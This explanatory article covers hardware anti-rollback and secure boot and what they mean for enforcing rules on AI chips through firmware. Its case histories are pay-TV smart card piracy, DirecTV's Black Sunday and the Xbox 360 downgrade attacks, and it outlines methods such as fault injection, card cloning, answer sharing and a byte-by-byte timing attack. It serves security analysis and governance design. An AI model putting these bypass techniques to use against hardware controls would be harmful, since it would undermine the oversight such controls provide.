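# How long hardware anti-rollback survives determined attackers, and what that implies for chip-based AI governance

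## What anti-rollback is and how its survival is measured

Anti-rollback is a security mechanism that stops a device from running outdated versions of its firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip or device. Phones, games consoles, servers and graphics chips use it. A maker signs each firmware release with a secret key, and the device checks the signature before running the release. A valid signature proves that the firmware came from the maker and has not been altered, but not that it is current. If the maker fixes a flaw in a later release, the flawed release still has a valid signature, so without anti-rollback, anyone who kept a copy could reinstall it and exploit the flaw.

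*Use Verified Boot*, the Android Open Source Project's guide for phone makers, describes an attacker who has only temporary control of a phone. The attacker installs an older, weaker version of Android, restarts the phone, and exploits the old flaw to take permanent control, including the power to switch off updates. But the attacker is often the customer. Ross Anderson warns in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that if a maker of programmable chips allows rollback, customers may be able to avoid upgrades by replaying old configurations. Pay-TV cards, consoles and, under most governance proposals, AI chips are also held by the people the rules are meant to restrict.

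### Secure boot

Anti-rollback is an addition to secure boot, the start-up sequence in which each stage checks the maker's signature on the next before running it. The processor first runs the boot ROM, code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the silicon. The boot ROM fetches the bootloader, a small program that prepares the rest of the system, from ordinary storage. It computes a short fingerprint of the bootloader and uses the maker's public key to check that the signature matches. The public key can verify signatures but cannot make them, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it out of the device. If the signature is valid, the bootloader runs and checks the operating system in the same way; otherwise, the device stops or tries to recover a good copy. The Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot* extends this chain from the hardware through the bootloader to every verified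 part of the system.

The first link in the chain, which nothing earlier can check, is called the root of trust. It is usually the boot ROM and the keys it uses. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, defines a root of trust partly by the fact that "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Unlike a flaw in the bootloader, which the maker can repair with an update, a flaw in the boot ROM lasts as long as the chip does.

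### The rule and the counter

Let *v* be the security version number inside a signed firmware release, and let *c* be the version counter, the minimum version that the device has on record. The anti-rollback rule has two parts:

- Run firmware of version *v* only if its signature is valid and *v* ≥ *c*.
- When the maker decides to retire the older versions, set *c* to *v*. Never lower it.

Take a device with *c* = 3 and three genuine releases.

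| Firmware version | Signature | With *c* = 3 | After the maker sets *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | valid | refused | refused |
| 3 | valid | runs | refused |
| 4 | valid | runs | runs |

Suppose version 4 fixes a flaw found in version 3. An owner who has installed version 4 can still go back to version 3 and use the flaw as long as the counter stays at 3. Raising the counter is a separate step from publishing the fix, and may come months later. Some designs make this separation explicit. In CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, written for the security block of data-centre chips, a release can be version 10 but set the minimum at 7, which leaves versions 7 to 9 usable until the operator commits to a higher minimum.

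The number *v* need not be the release number that customers see. Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, a design document from the chip designer Arm, recommends a separate security counter that rises only when a release fixes a security flaw. Two releases with the same counter value can then replace each other freely. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, noted in January 2022 that a maker who wants old code back can sign it again under a higher number. The rule therefore blocks the old signed package but not the code inside it, which only the maker can bring back.

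Many chips store *c* in eFuses, bits that the chip can write once and never erase. Designers use the number of blown fuses as the value, because an ordinary binary number would require erasing bits. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100), for example, turns two ones back into zeros. With eight fuses, 3 is 11100000 and 4 is 11110000, so each increase burns one more fuse and a decrease is physically impossible. This means *n* fuses allow only *n* increases. Microchip, a chip maker, documents a 256-bit counter for the minimum acceptable firmware revision, while CHIPS Alliance uses 32 bits as an example. When the fuses run out, the device still enforces the last minimum but can't raise it to retire more firmware versions.

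Other kinds of storage can hold the counter if they behave the same way. Ban lists the properties: only trusted code may raise the value, nothing may lower it, it must stop at its maximum instead of wrapping to zero, and it must survive power loss for the life of the device.

### Four conditions

The rule works only while the signing key stays secret, the counter cannot go down, the code that compares *v* with *c* is correct and actually runs, and the maker raises *c* in time.

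Anyone who obtains the signing key can sign any code with any version number, so the counter no longer protects the device. An attacker can also get code signed without stealing the key. In the IETF's example, the key is locked inside a dedicated security module, but the attacker takes over the internet-connected server that sends signing requests to the module. Regenscheid advises manufacturers to plan for a compromised key, for instance by replacing the device's stored public keys in an update. Public keys stored in the boot ROM can't be replaced this way.

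An attacker can defeat a counter without decrementing it. If the minimum allowed version is recorded in ordinary memory outside the chip, next to the firmware, someone with physical access can replace both with an older matching pair, and the device's version check will still pass. Ban therefore requires a protected counter wherever an attacker can rewrite the firmware's storage.

The comparison may contain a programming mistake, or the chip may fail to carry it out. A processor computes correctly only while its power, clock and reset signals stay within certain limits. In fault injection, also called glitching, an attacker disturbs one of these signals to make the chip err, for example by skipping a check, which can defeat even correct code.

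Because of physical attacks like these, the literature often describes hardware as tamper-resistant or tamper-evident. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to interfere with, while tamper-evident hardware may not stop an attacker but will show detectable signs of interference, which help only if somebody checks for them.

The fourth condition depends on the maker's conduct, and the best measurement of it comes from phones. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer (2024) studied trusted applications, the small signed programs that handle fingerprints, payments and similar secrets in a protected part of a phone's processor. They extracted 35,541 of them from 1,330 firmware images by the five most common vendors and looked for 37 known vulnerabilities. They found 2,582 cases in which a phone would still load a flawed version after its maker had issued a fix. In 265 of these, the vulnerability was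 still present in the latest firmware. To demonstrate the practical risk, they broke into two major platforms on fully updated phones. Samsung told them that models released after the Galaxy S22 have rollback protection and that the affected older phones cannot receive it. CCC's *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk at a German hackers' congress in December 2025, still treated missing rollback protection on Android as widespread.

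### Why makers hesitate

Makers leave the counter alone partly out of neglect, but they also have decent reasons to do so. If an update fails, a device can fall back on its previous firmware, provided it has kept that firmware and the counter still permits it. Ban therefore has the device raise the counter only after the new firmware has started and passed a health check. Espressif, which makes small networked chips, describes the same order in its documentation, *Rollback and Anti-Rollback*.

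Raising the minimum version number by mistake is worse than raising it late. CHIPS Alliance warns that nobody can undo an increase, and that the only way out is a new release with a number at least as high. If the lowest permitted release will not start on some units, those units are unusable until the maker finds a way to deliver another. The number of fuses also limits how often the minimum can be raised. PSA Certified, a security certification scheme for connected devices, tells chip makers to include enough bits for all the updates they expect, which means guessing years ahead how many serious flaws will turn up. Phone makers may also delay an increase so they can keep testing past releases with the matching older firmware, according to *verified boot*, documentation from Copperhead, a maker of hardened Android software.

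Busch and colleagues concluded that uncoordinated use of anti-rollback might leave phones as a whole less safe. They found that vendors tended to raise a counter only after a severe flaw, so attackers could tell from an increase which program was worth studying. The same program was often running on other models whose counters had not been raised.

*BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* (Regenscheid, 2014) recommends mechanisms to prevent a return to an "earlier authentic version" of the BIOS, but lets administrators authorise a rollback or disable the protection, depending on their security and availability needs. This is sensible when the administrator is on the defender's side, but it offers no protection against an administrator who is the attacker.

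Raising the minimum version in a new release also has no effect on a device that never installs that release. When Google patched a serious flaw in its Chromecast television device and turned on anti-rollback in the same update, the technology news site 9to5Google advised readers who wanted to modify theirs to keep the update from installing. The IETF treats a device that has been offline for a long time as a separate threat, because it will accept an old release as the newest one. A confirmation prompt may stop an intruder on the network. If the user is the attacker, the IETF suggests an online check, such as a trusted time server, which requires the device to go online.

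### Three clocks

How long such a protection lasts depends on which event stops the clock. The survival time of a protection runs from the launch of the product to the public break, meaning the first published or openly sold defeat of that protection:

survival time = date of public break − date of launch

Survival is measured separately for each protection in a product, because a console may lose one in its first year and keep another for ten years. For example, a flaw in a game that lets a player run unapproved programs for an hour does not defeat secure boot.

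A second measure is the time from launch to a cheap, repeatable break, one that an ordinary owner can carry out or buy without a laboratory or rare skill. This can come long after the first break, which may take experts months and ruin several devices. A first break like this is enough to extract a secret shared by every unit, but it is little help to someone who needs ten thousand altered machines. The gap between the two also tends to shrink. In 1991 IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. *Tamper Resistance* calls this scheme a bit dated because outsiders now rent the equipment that once only organisations could afford.

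The third measure is the life of a fix, the time from the maker's release of a repair to the next public defeat of a device that has it. It matters most where the maker keeps patching and attackers keep breaking the device for years. Anti-rollback affects this measure directly, because a fix that an owner can uninstall has a life of zero against that owner. Busch and colleagues consider a flaw's life over only when devices can no longer return to the flawed version, which is later than the patch's release or even its installation on every device.

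Some products have had no public break. Statisticians call such observations censored, a term from medical trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. If a console went on sale six years ago and nobody has publicly broken its secure boot, we know only that its survival time is more than six years. Leaving such cases out makes protections look weaker than they are. Suppose three products were broken after 2, 3 and 4 years and a fourth is still unbroken after 10. Without the fourth, the average is 3 years. Counting it as a failure at 10 years gives 4.75 years, which is the lowest the true average could be. The median is safer because it is 3.5 years no matter when, or whether, the fourth product is broken.

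Public dates err in the other direction too. Somebody who breaks a protection may keep quiet in order to sell the method, to go on using it, or because the employer is an intelligence service. The date of the public break is therefore an upper bound on the date of the first secret one:

date of first secret break ≤ date of public break

The first successful break and the first public break have the same date if the people who published were also the first to succeed. If a product has no public break, its survival time is censored, and there is no upper bound on how long its anti-rollback lasted. A product that has gone ten years without a public break may have been broken secretly in its first year, or not at all.

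Long survival can also mean that few people tried to attack. Anderson recalls in *Tamper Resistance* that until about 1995 smartcard makers could rely on small size, obscure designs and the scarcity of chip-testing tools, and that cards used only in mobile phones had no capable, motivated opponents. Survival time is evidence of strength only where someone had a reason to attack, so pay television and games consoles provide better evidence than most hardware.

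An owner can escape a rule delivered to AI chips as firmware, like any other firmware update, if they can reinstall the release that preceded it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, therefore lists rollback protection as one of three hardware features that a chip must already have for a firmware licence to work. The licence binds only chips whose anti-rollback counter is higher than the version number of the last signed release without the licence.

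## Pay-TV smart cards in the 1990s and 2000s

Satellite television provides one of the longest public records of security hardware held by people who wanted to defeat it. A satellite sends the same signal to every dish beneath it, so the broadcaster scrambles the picture and relies on a receiver, called a set-top box, to unscramble it only for customers who have paid. The box needs a smart card, a plastic card with a small processor and memory. Every few seconds, the broadcaster sends a short message along with the picture. The card uses its secret keys to turn the message into a temporary key, which the box uses to unscramble the next few seconds.

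Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, another chapter of *Security Engineering*, explains that cost determined how designers divided the system between the set-top box and the smart card. Unscrambling video required a custom chip, which made sense only if manufacturers produced it in bulk and left it in place for years, so it went in the box. Designers expected pirates to attack the keys, so they put the keys on a card that cost a few dollars and was small enough to mail. When pirates broke a card, the broadcaster could send subscribers new cards without replacing the boxes.

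A card swap has much the same effect as raising a version counter, since it permanently retires a flawed generation. Unlike a firmware update, it can also fix a flaw in the chip itself, because the replacement card contains new silicon. But operators disliked issuing cards more than once a year, Anderson writes, because each round cost several dollars per subscriber and a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month.

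### Sky and VideoCrypt

The British satellite broadcaster Sky used the VideoCrypt system, with smart cards from News Datacom (later NDS). In early 1993 somebody obtained the secret function that the cards used to compute their keys. Kuhn (1996), in *Some technical details about Videocrypt*, could not say whether an employee of the manufacturer had leaked it or an outsider had read it out of a card. Most of the affected stations shared one function and differed only in a small table of keys, so obtaining it compromised several channels at once. Pirates programmed the function into cheap processors and sold them as clone cards, which computed the right keys but had no code to carry out a deactivation command.

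Sky responded by mailing out new cards, the 09 series, in the spring of 1994. When it switched the broadcast over to them on 18 May, every clone of the old 07 card stopped working. It made the same kind of switch to the 10 series on 31 October 1995. Kuhn suspected that Sky had planned the first switch for August and brought it forward, because a month code in the broadcast jumped from May to August on the day of that switch.

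Each card swap held pirates off for only a limited time. Kuhn says they took "a long time" to recover, while Anderson says they were selling clones of a new card within months. Since Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards by the middle of 1995, the 09 card can't have stayed secure for much more than a year. The 10 card was broken too. Kuhn's lecture slides, *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, include a picture of a pirate device built from a 10 card.

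Between card swaps, Sky and News Datacom used electronic countermeasures, signals that disable pirate cards over the air. The pirate cards were simplified copies, so they reacted slightly differently from genuine cards to unusual messages. When the broadcaster sent such messages, the pirate cards produced wrong keys until the pirates found and corrected the discrepancy. A more powerful version put instructions in the broadcast for the card to execute, so the broadcaster could change the behaviour of cards already in people's homes. Anderson rates this among the more effective tricks, but Kuhn says each such trick worked for only a few days.

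Kuhn's own remedy was to stop putting the same secret in every card. In one of his examples, the broadcaster has 300 keys in ten groups of 30, and each card holds one key from each group. Suppose pirates open 20 cards and extract everything in them. The chance that they now have a particular key on some other subscriber's card is

1 − (29/30)²⁰ ≈ 0.49

The broadcaster can still reach that subscriber securely through any key the pirates lack, so it needs to replace the card only if they have all ten. The probability of that is about 0.49¹⁰, or 0.08%. In a system with ten million subscribers, the broadcaster would replace about 8,000 cards instead of all of them. If designers build the scheme in from the start, it makes a break much cheaper to repair, although it doesn't make any single card harder to break.

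### DirecTV's four cards

DirecTV, the American satellite broadcaster, also bought its cards from NDS. Its first card, known as the F card, launched on 17 June 1994, when a shop in Jackson, Mississippi, sold the first receiver, according to Next TV's *Driving DirecTV Forward* (2004). The first pirate sales are harder to date, but by June 1996 DirecTV and NDS were suing people who distributed counterfeit cards. One defendant had 142 of them and owed $10,000 for each, according to Next TV's *Court Awards $2M For DBS Piracy Damages*. The F card therefore survived for two years at most.

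The H card followed in late 1996. Zetter's 2008 Wired article, *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All*, reports that people thought it virtually uncrackable. NDS was still phasing it in when word arrived that two Bulgarians working for a Canadian pirate, Ron Ereiser, had cracked it. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (January 2001) describes four years of free viewing on altered H cards, so the first were in use in about early 1997, within months of the changeover from the F card.

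New DirecTV receivers came with H cards until early 1999 and HU cards after that. The HU card resisted longer, but The Register reported hacked versions on the grey market in January 2001, roughly two years after the card's introduction. In April 2002 DirecTV began mailing a fourth card to all its customers.

| Card | Introduced | Earliest dated sign of piracy | End of service |
|---|---|---|---|
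| F | June 1994 | by June 1996 | replaced by the H card from late 1996 |
| H | late 1996 | about early 1997 | October 2002 |
| HU | about early 1999 | January 2001 | April 2004 |
| Fourth card | April 2002 | none public | not dated |

The dates when the H and HU cards went out of service come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in *DIRECTV, Inc. v. William Turner* (2006), a case against a customer who had bought pirate equipment. The court says DirecTV "issued" each card until those dates, but they make more sense as the dates when support ended, because new receivers had stopped coming with H cards years before October 2002.

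The H card remained in service for more than three years after its successor, the HU card, appeared. Pirates did not need to break the HU card during that time, because the broadcast still worked with the H card. Working H cards became valuable. In November 2000, Turner paid $335 for a receiver that the seller advertised as including a "good h card". Anti-rollback fails in the same way when a maker publishes a fix but does not raise the minimum version.

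DirecTV delayed because swapping cards was expensive and could cut off subscribers. The 2002 swap involved more than 15 million cards over six months. Each card cost less than $10, but with postage, printing and customer support, the total was "several tens of millions of dollars", according to an executive quoted in Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*. Customers had three weeks to activate the new card, according to Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002). Those who ignored the mailing would lose service, so the company tested it on focus groups. DirecTV called its design "renewable security", and this was its third renewal in nearly eight years. If each fix lasts between a few months and a couple of years, and a new one comes only every two or three years, the system is left open to piracy for long stretches.

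### Black Sunday

Pirates of DirecTV's H card mostly altered the memory of genuine cards to make every channel available, whereas Sky's pirates had built clones. DirecTV could write to the same memory by satellite, through the set-top box. In the 1990s it broadcast a program that searched cards for pirate code and damaged the software of any card that contained it. The pirates then learned to make a card read-only after altering it.

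More than a year before Black Sunday, DirecTV got around this by sending a few bytes of data to every H card and reprogramming the set-top boxes to reject cards that didn't have them. Owners of read-only cards had to add the bytes by hand or make the card writable again. DirecTV kept adding data until November 2000, in sixty-three updates by The Register's count. By then the pirates had worked out that the bytes were pieces of a program, and that DirecTV could probably use it to disable their cards permanently.

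DirecTV sent the command on the evening of Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. The program wrote an endless loop into a write-once part of the card's memory, so an altered card got stuck instead of supplying keys. According to a web post reproduced in Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*, the first eight bytes of every hacked card now spelled "GAME OVER".

One pirate called the wait since November "a big mystery". A possible explanation is that, as Anderson observed, an operator does best to let a pirate build up customers before cutting those customers off, because the failure then ruins the pirate's reputation with more people. Cutting them off the week before the biggest sports broadcast of the year would have suited that purpose.

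Nobody has published a reliable count of the cards destroyed. The usual figures, 100,000 cards and 98% of the pirates' capacity to steal the signal, both come from the Coding Horror post, which introduces them with "Some estimate" and gives neither a source nor the total used to calculate the 98%. The Register wrote of "thousands" of cards and Wired of "tens of thousands". *Where piracy and profits converge* (Sullivan, 2002) gives 300,000 pirates, apparently on the word of an unnamed source. DirecTV's spokesman would not confirm the strike. It is fair to conclude little more than that most people with altered H cards lost their picture that night. Pirates who used a computer to imitate a card kept theirs.

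The effect didn't last. Wired reports that pirates soon found a way to "jump-start the cards", and Sullivan's source said that most were stealing the signal again within months. The Kansas case provides some dated evidence of the trade in unloopers, devices that restored cards DirecTV had disabled. Turner received one piece of pirate equipment that a dealer had shipped around 31 March 2001, ten weeks after Black Sunday, and bought an unlooper for $129 on about 9 April. The court did not establish that his purchases revived cards disabled in that attack, but they show that dealers were still selling such equipment.

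The write-once memory worked as its designers promised. Nobody could erase what DirecTV had written there, so a revived card still carried the mark. But the mark disables a card only if the processor reads it and acts on it, so whoever revived the card must have got the processor past that step. A version counter made of eFuses has the same weakness. Blown fuses secure one of the four conditions for anti-rollback, that the recorded minimum never goes down, but they cannot guarantee that the processor will compare the firmware with that minimum every time it starts. Fault injection is one way to make it skip the comparison.

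### Hired experts

Most sellers of pirate cards could not break a card themselves, so they hired someone who could. In Canada, where dealing in pirated American satellite services was not considered illegal until 2002, syndicates of dealers pooled about $50,000 to have a programmer reverse engineer the latest card, according to Wired. Hacked cards sold for about $200, so the first 250 sales covered the fee. The British pirate Chris Cary paid a Canadian company $105,000 for the design of a Sky card and sold the forgeries through a front company in Ireland. An attack costing tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars could thus force a broadcaster to replace its cards at a cost of tens of millions.

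Christopher Tarnovsky worked on both sides of this market. He had maintained cryptographic computers for the US Army, and in 1996, while he was stationed in Germany, his colonel sold him a satellite system with two broken pirate cards, which he learned to repair. Ereiser then offered him $20,000 to fix cards that DirecTV's countermeasures had disabled, and Tarnovsky says he could undo a new countermeasure in minutes. NDS hired him at $65,000 a year to look for holes in its software and monitor his old associates undercover. For a while it paid him through HarperCollins, a book publisher also owned by Rupert Murdoch. Tarnovsky says the countermeasures he created included Black Sunday.

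While working undercover, Tarnovsky gave Ereiser a program for making pirate DirecTV cards, in what NDS and DirecTV called Operation Johnny Walker. The program could make only a limited number of cards, and the companies could disable them whenever they chose. Some pirate cards may therefore have existed with the consent of the legitimate cards' maker, so the date a hacked card went on sale does not always show when attackers succeeded without help.

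Occasionally pirates did not need an expert. Anderson describes someone who bought a second-hand computer, looked through its hard disk out of curiosity, and recovered a pay-TV operator's entire subscriber management system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts then wrote software that fully imitated a subscriber's card, except that it ignored commands to switch off. Making the card more tamper-resistant would not have prevented this, because the keys came from the computer's disk.

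### The sabotage lawsuits

In March 2002 Canal Plus, a French pay-TV company that made its own cards, sued NDS for about $1.1 billion. It alleged that an NDS laboratory in Israel had broken the Canal Plus card and that NDS had arranged for the secret code to appear on DR7.com, a website for pirates, in March 1999. Canal Plus said that nearly three million of its four million users in Italy were at one point watching for free. Pinsent Masons' *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless* reported that NDS rejected the claim. The case never reached a verdict. In 2012 the BBC programme *Panorama* made a similar allegation about ON Digital, a British broadcaster that used Canal Plus cards and whose successor closed in 2002. NDS denied that too, according to Advanced Television's *NDS denies BBC pay-TV hack claims* (2012).

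A second suit did go to a jury. EchoStar, which ran the Dish Network satellite service, bought its cards from NDS's main competitor. In 2003 it sued NDS, alleging that NDS had reverse engineered those cards and opened Dish Network to piracy. EchoStar had replaced more than 9 million cards and reportedly wanted as much as $1 billion, according to Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008). Tarnovsky told the court that NDS had hired him to develop pirating software but denied using it against EchoStar, according to InternetNews' *Hacker Dishes on News Corp. Pirating* (2008). NDS's lawyers replied that EchoStar's system had long been insecure, and that descriptions of its weaknesses were online as early as 1998.

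In May 2008, the jury found that NDS had violated the US Communications Act and two sections of California's penal code, but it cleared NDS of racketeering and of breaking the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It put EchoStar's actual damages at $45.69 on each of two counts, which Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* identified as the price of a single smart card. EchoStar chose $1,500 in statutory damages under the Communications Act and one of the penal code sections. Under the other section it took actual damages, which California law tripled to $137.07. In its 2012 amended judgment in *Echostar Satellite Corp. v. NDS Group PLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California forbade NDS to intercept EchoStar's signal and ordered EchoStar to pay $17.9 million of NDS's legal fees.

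The size of the award suggests that the jury did not hold NDS responsible for the mass piracy. But NDS never disputed that its engineers had extracted the code from its competitor's card in the late 1990s. Detailed instructions for hacking that card appeared online in December 2000, so a well-equipped laboratory had the card's secrets about a year or more earlier. Private breaks like this are rarely documented, and this one came to light only because the two companies went to court.

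### Later cards and card sharing

DirecTV's fourth card seems to have ended the run of quick defeats. In March 2004 the company signed a new six-year contract with NDS, according to informitv's *NDS reports results* (2004). That December it announced that its current NDS cards "have not been hacked", according to Widescreen Review's *Satellite Television Pirate Sentenced To Seven Years By A Federal Judge* (2004). After the EchoStar verdict in 2008, NDS claimed a "current record of zero piracy", according to Daswani's *NDS Escapes $1 Billion Piracy Claims*. By then Sky's digital service also used NDS cards. No public break of the later DirecTV or Sky cards is known, so both count as censored cases. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the assurances came from NDS, which sold the cards, and DirecTV, one of its largest customers.

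If the claims are true, the fourth DirecTV card went at least six years without a public break, compared with at most two years for the F card and about two for the HU card. Better chips explain part of the improvement. Card makers built secret algorithms into the processor's circuitry, so attackers had to reconstruct thousands of logic gates instead of reading out a program. Anderson says this left only a handful of laboratories capable of an attack. The industry won over many of them with consultancy deals and sponsorship, and it watched the others.

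Legal enforcement also grew harsher. The pirate in the Widescreen Review report was sentenced to seven years in prison and ordered to pay $24 million in restitution. When Cary fled an open prison in Britain, Sky's private detectives traced him to New Zealand. NDS also kept replacing cards and sending countermeasures over the air, which NDS Group's *Form 10-K* (2006), its annual report to American regulators, describes as standing policy. The later cards' record therefore reflects hired opponents, frightened dealers and regular replacement as well as the strength of the chip, and nobody has separated these effects.

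Pirates could also watch a channel without breaking a card. Kuhn pointed out in 1996 that every VideoCrypt box tuned to a channel sent its card the same challenge and received the same 60-bit answer every 2.5 seconds. One paying subscriber could therefore supply the answers for everyone else. In the 1990s, subscribers recorded an evening's answers and posted them on a web page, and others who had videotaped the scrambled programme used a computer to unscramble it later. Anderson calls this a minor nuisance, because few viewers would connect a computer to their set-top box. Sharing the answers live was still only a proposal at the time.

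Broadband made live sharing practical. Each receiver needed only 60 bits every 2.5 seconds, or 24 bits per second, so a server with one genuine card could supply a thousand receivers with about 24 kilobits per second, less than many dial-up modems could carry. A stronger card would not stop this, because the server uses an unmodified card with a paid subscription. In VideoCrypt, the fault lay in the boxes, which added nothing of their own to the exchange with the card, so an answer meant for one box also worked in others. The broadcaster had to either replace the boxes, which the removable card was supposed to make unnecessary, or find the subscriber who was sharing. Kuhn warned sharers that the answers they published might contain a hidden mark identifying their card.

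## Xbox 360 and its version fuses

When pirates broke a pay-TV card, the broadcaster could mail its customers a new one. Microsoft could not do that for the Xbox 360, a games console launched on 22 November 2005, because its security hardware was part of the main processor. Microsoft could fix the console's firmware with updates. To stop owners from undoing these updates, the processor included version counters made of eFuses.

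Steil and Domke (2007) wrote that the Xbox 360 was probably the console with "the most sophisticated security system to date" when they announced *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard*, a lecture on how hackers had got past that system. The attacks continued until 2025, and the hobbyists behind them published much of what they did.

### Fuses, keys and counters

The processor has 768 eFuses in twelve rows of 64. According to Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, a page from a volunteer project that brought Linux to the console, two rows hold factory settings, such as whether the unit is for customers or game developers. Four rows hold a secret key unique to each console. One row is the version counter for the bootloader. The last five rows, with 320 fuses, are the counter for the system software and have room for about 80 updates, so each update uses about four fuses.

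DeBusschere and McCambridge describe the start-up sequence in *Modern Game Console Exploitation* (2012). The boot ROM loads the bootloader, which checks its own version against one fuse counter, and a later stage uses the other counter to decide which system updates to apply. The system software includes a hypervisor, a small program that has full control of the processor and allows only code signed by Microsoft to run. Games run with fewer privileges.

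The Xbox 360 checks its system software more strictly than the usual anti-rollback rule requires. The version record stored with the software must match the fuses exactly, or the console will not start.

The two counters have different protection against a false version number. Microsoft's signature covers the number in the bootloader, so nobody else can change it. The console authenticates the system software's version record with the secret key in its own fuses rather than a Microsoft signature, and this choice caused most of the trouble with downgrading.

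### The first flaw and the first burned fuse

Hackers defeated the disc drive first. By May 2006 they had altered its firmware so that the console accepted copied games. This did not affect secure boot, because any change to a game would have invalidated Microsoft's signature. The copies therefore had to be identical to the originals. DeBusschere and McCambridge note that people who wanted to run Linux had little interest in this and kept working on the processor.

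Anonymous Hacker (2007), in *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, traced the flaw that attackers used to version 4532 of the system software, an update Microsoft released on 31 October 2006. The hypervisor checked only half of a number that programs passed to it but then used the whole number, which let an attacker make it run unsigned code. The US government's vulnerability database lists the next release, 4548, as affected too (NVD, *CVE-2007-1220 Detail*). The attack used a modified copy of the game *King Kong*, and the owner had to repeat it every time the console started.

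The advisory gives dates that accounts of such attacks usually omit. The attack first worked in private on 16 November 2006. The hackers first tried to contact Microsoft on 15 December, demonstrated the attack in public on 30 December, and gave Microsoft full details on 3 January 2007. Microsoft released a patch, version 4552, on 9 January, and the hackers published everything on 28 February. Secure boot survived for thirteen months if measured to the public demonstration, but the attack had already worked in private six weeks earlier.

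The flaw was in the newest release, so an attacker did not need an old one, and none of the four conditions for anti-rollback had failed. Versions before 4532 did not have the flaw, so for ten weeks owners who had not updated had safer software than those who were up to date.

Sources disagree about which update first burned a fuse to block a return to older system software. Free60's page on the fuses says it was the update from 4532 or 4548 to "4598". But Free60's list of releases and The Cutting Room Floor's *Xbox 360*, a catalogue of differences between versions, both go straight from 4552 in January 2007 to 5759 in May. Another Free60 page says that burned fuses keep out anything older than 4552. The "4598" is almost certainly a slip for 4552, which would make the January 2007 patch the first update to burn a fuse. Blocking older versions at that point also makes sense as policy, because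 4552 was the first update to fix a serious flaw.

According to Free60, Microsoft at first intended to burn fuses only when an update fixed a critical flaw, but then burned them at every update. By December 2007, hobbyists were already calling this "obligatory".

The new policy uses up a limited supply of fuses on updates that may only change the menus, but with room for 80 updates, Microsoft had enough to do this. Each update also retires flaws that nobody has found yet. Because every update comes with a burn, attackers cannot tell from the burn which fixes matter, which avoids the problem that Busch and colleagues found in phones.

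### The forged version number

The January patch kept the flawed hypervisor off updated consoles for seven and a half months. On 24 August, Engadget's *eFuse blown, 360 homebrew now possible* (2007) reported that a group had returned an updated console to a vulnerable version. The group did this by forging the number that the console compared with the processor's eFuses, though the article wrongly said they had altered one of the fuses.

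They could do so because of how the console authenticated its version record. It computed a short code from the record and its secret key, stored the code, and at start-up computed it again and compared the two. Anyone who has the key used to check the record can therefore also forge a valid code for any version number, which is not true of a public key. Each console's secret key is inside its processor, so every owner physically possesses it.

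Microsoft may have had a practical reason for this design. If the count depends on how many updates a particular console has installed, as Free60's description suggests, Microsoft cannot sign one record for all consoles in advance. Each console has to write its own record, and it must not contain Microsoft's signing key. Microsoft could have had each console request a signature over the internet, but in 2005 many consoles never went online.

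At first, the key seemed safe. DeBusschere and McCambridge describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which an owner needed the key to return to a vulnerable version, but needed a vulnerable version to read the key. A hacker called arnezami found a way around it. When the console compared a false code with the right one, the time it took revealed whether part of the guess was correct. The code was 16 bytes long, and each byte has 256 possible values. Without the leak, an attacker might need as many as

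256¹⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

guesses. If the attacker can confirm each byte separately, the maximum is

16 × 256 = 4,096

Another hacker, Robinsod, built equipment to make the measurements. By 22 September the proof of concept had become a full public release, according to Hackaday's *Timing Attack XBox 360 Kernel Downgrade* (2007). The attack required a commercial add-on chip, a small home-made circuit and some software, so a patient hobbyist could carry it out, but most owners could not.

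The third condition, that the checking code is correct and actually runs, did not hold. The code ran, and the version number matched the fuses, but the console had accepted a forged number as genuine. To make an old release match, the attackers had to write a higher number in its record, and they never needed to lower the count in the fuses.

An owner who had downgraded could use the old hypervisor flaw to read the console's key, and could then forge version records without guessing. In Free60's *Timing Attack* (2007), arnezami explains that the key lets an owner choose which of Microsoft's versions to run, but that Microsoft's signature still prevents any changes to them. Two of those versions happened to contain a serious flaw, so an owner could get around this limit by running one of them.

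### Why the repair took two years

The faulty comparison was in the bootloader, and Microsoft initially corrected it only in newly built consoles. An update of 4 December 2007 changed the system software but not the bootloader, so existing consoles remained vulnerable to the timing attack, as Free60 reported that week. DeBusschere and McCambridge say this exposure ended in the summer of 2009. Microsoft failed to meet the fourth condition, that the maker raises the minimum in time, because it was burning fuses for the system software at every update but not for the bootloader.

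Caution probably explains part of the delay. On 11 August 2009 Microsoft released the first update that overwrote the bootloader on consoles already in people's homes. In a statement that day, Domke and Steil (2009), who led Free60, warned that a failure during this step would ruin the console beyond repair. They wrote that about one in a thousand such updates fails on other systems, which would put tens of thousands of consoles at risk. They had their own reasons to discourage updating, and they gave no count of consoles that failed.

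Microsoft had never taken this risk before, so they suspected that the company was closing a particular hole, one that Free60 already knew about. Free60 had been preparing an attack for some time and published it in November 2009, three months after the update. The attack brought back the flawed hypervisor of late 2006 and took control automatically every time the console started, without the *King Kong* disc.

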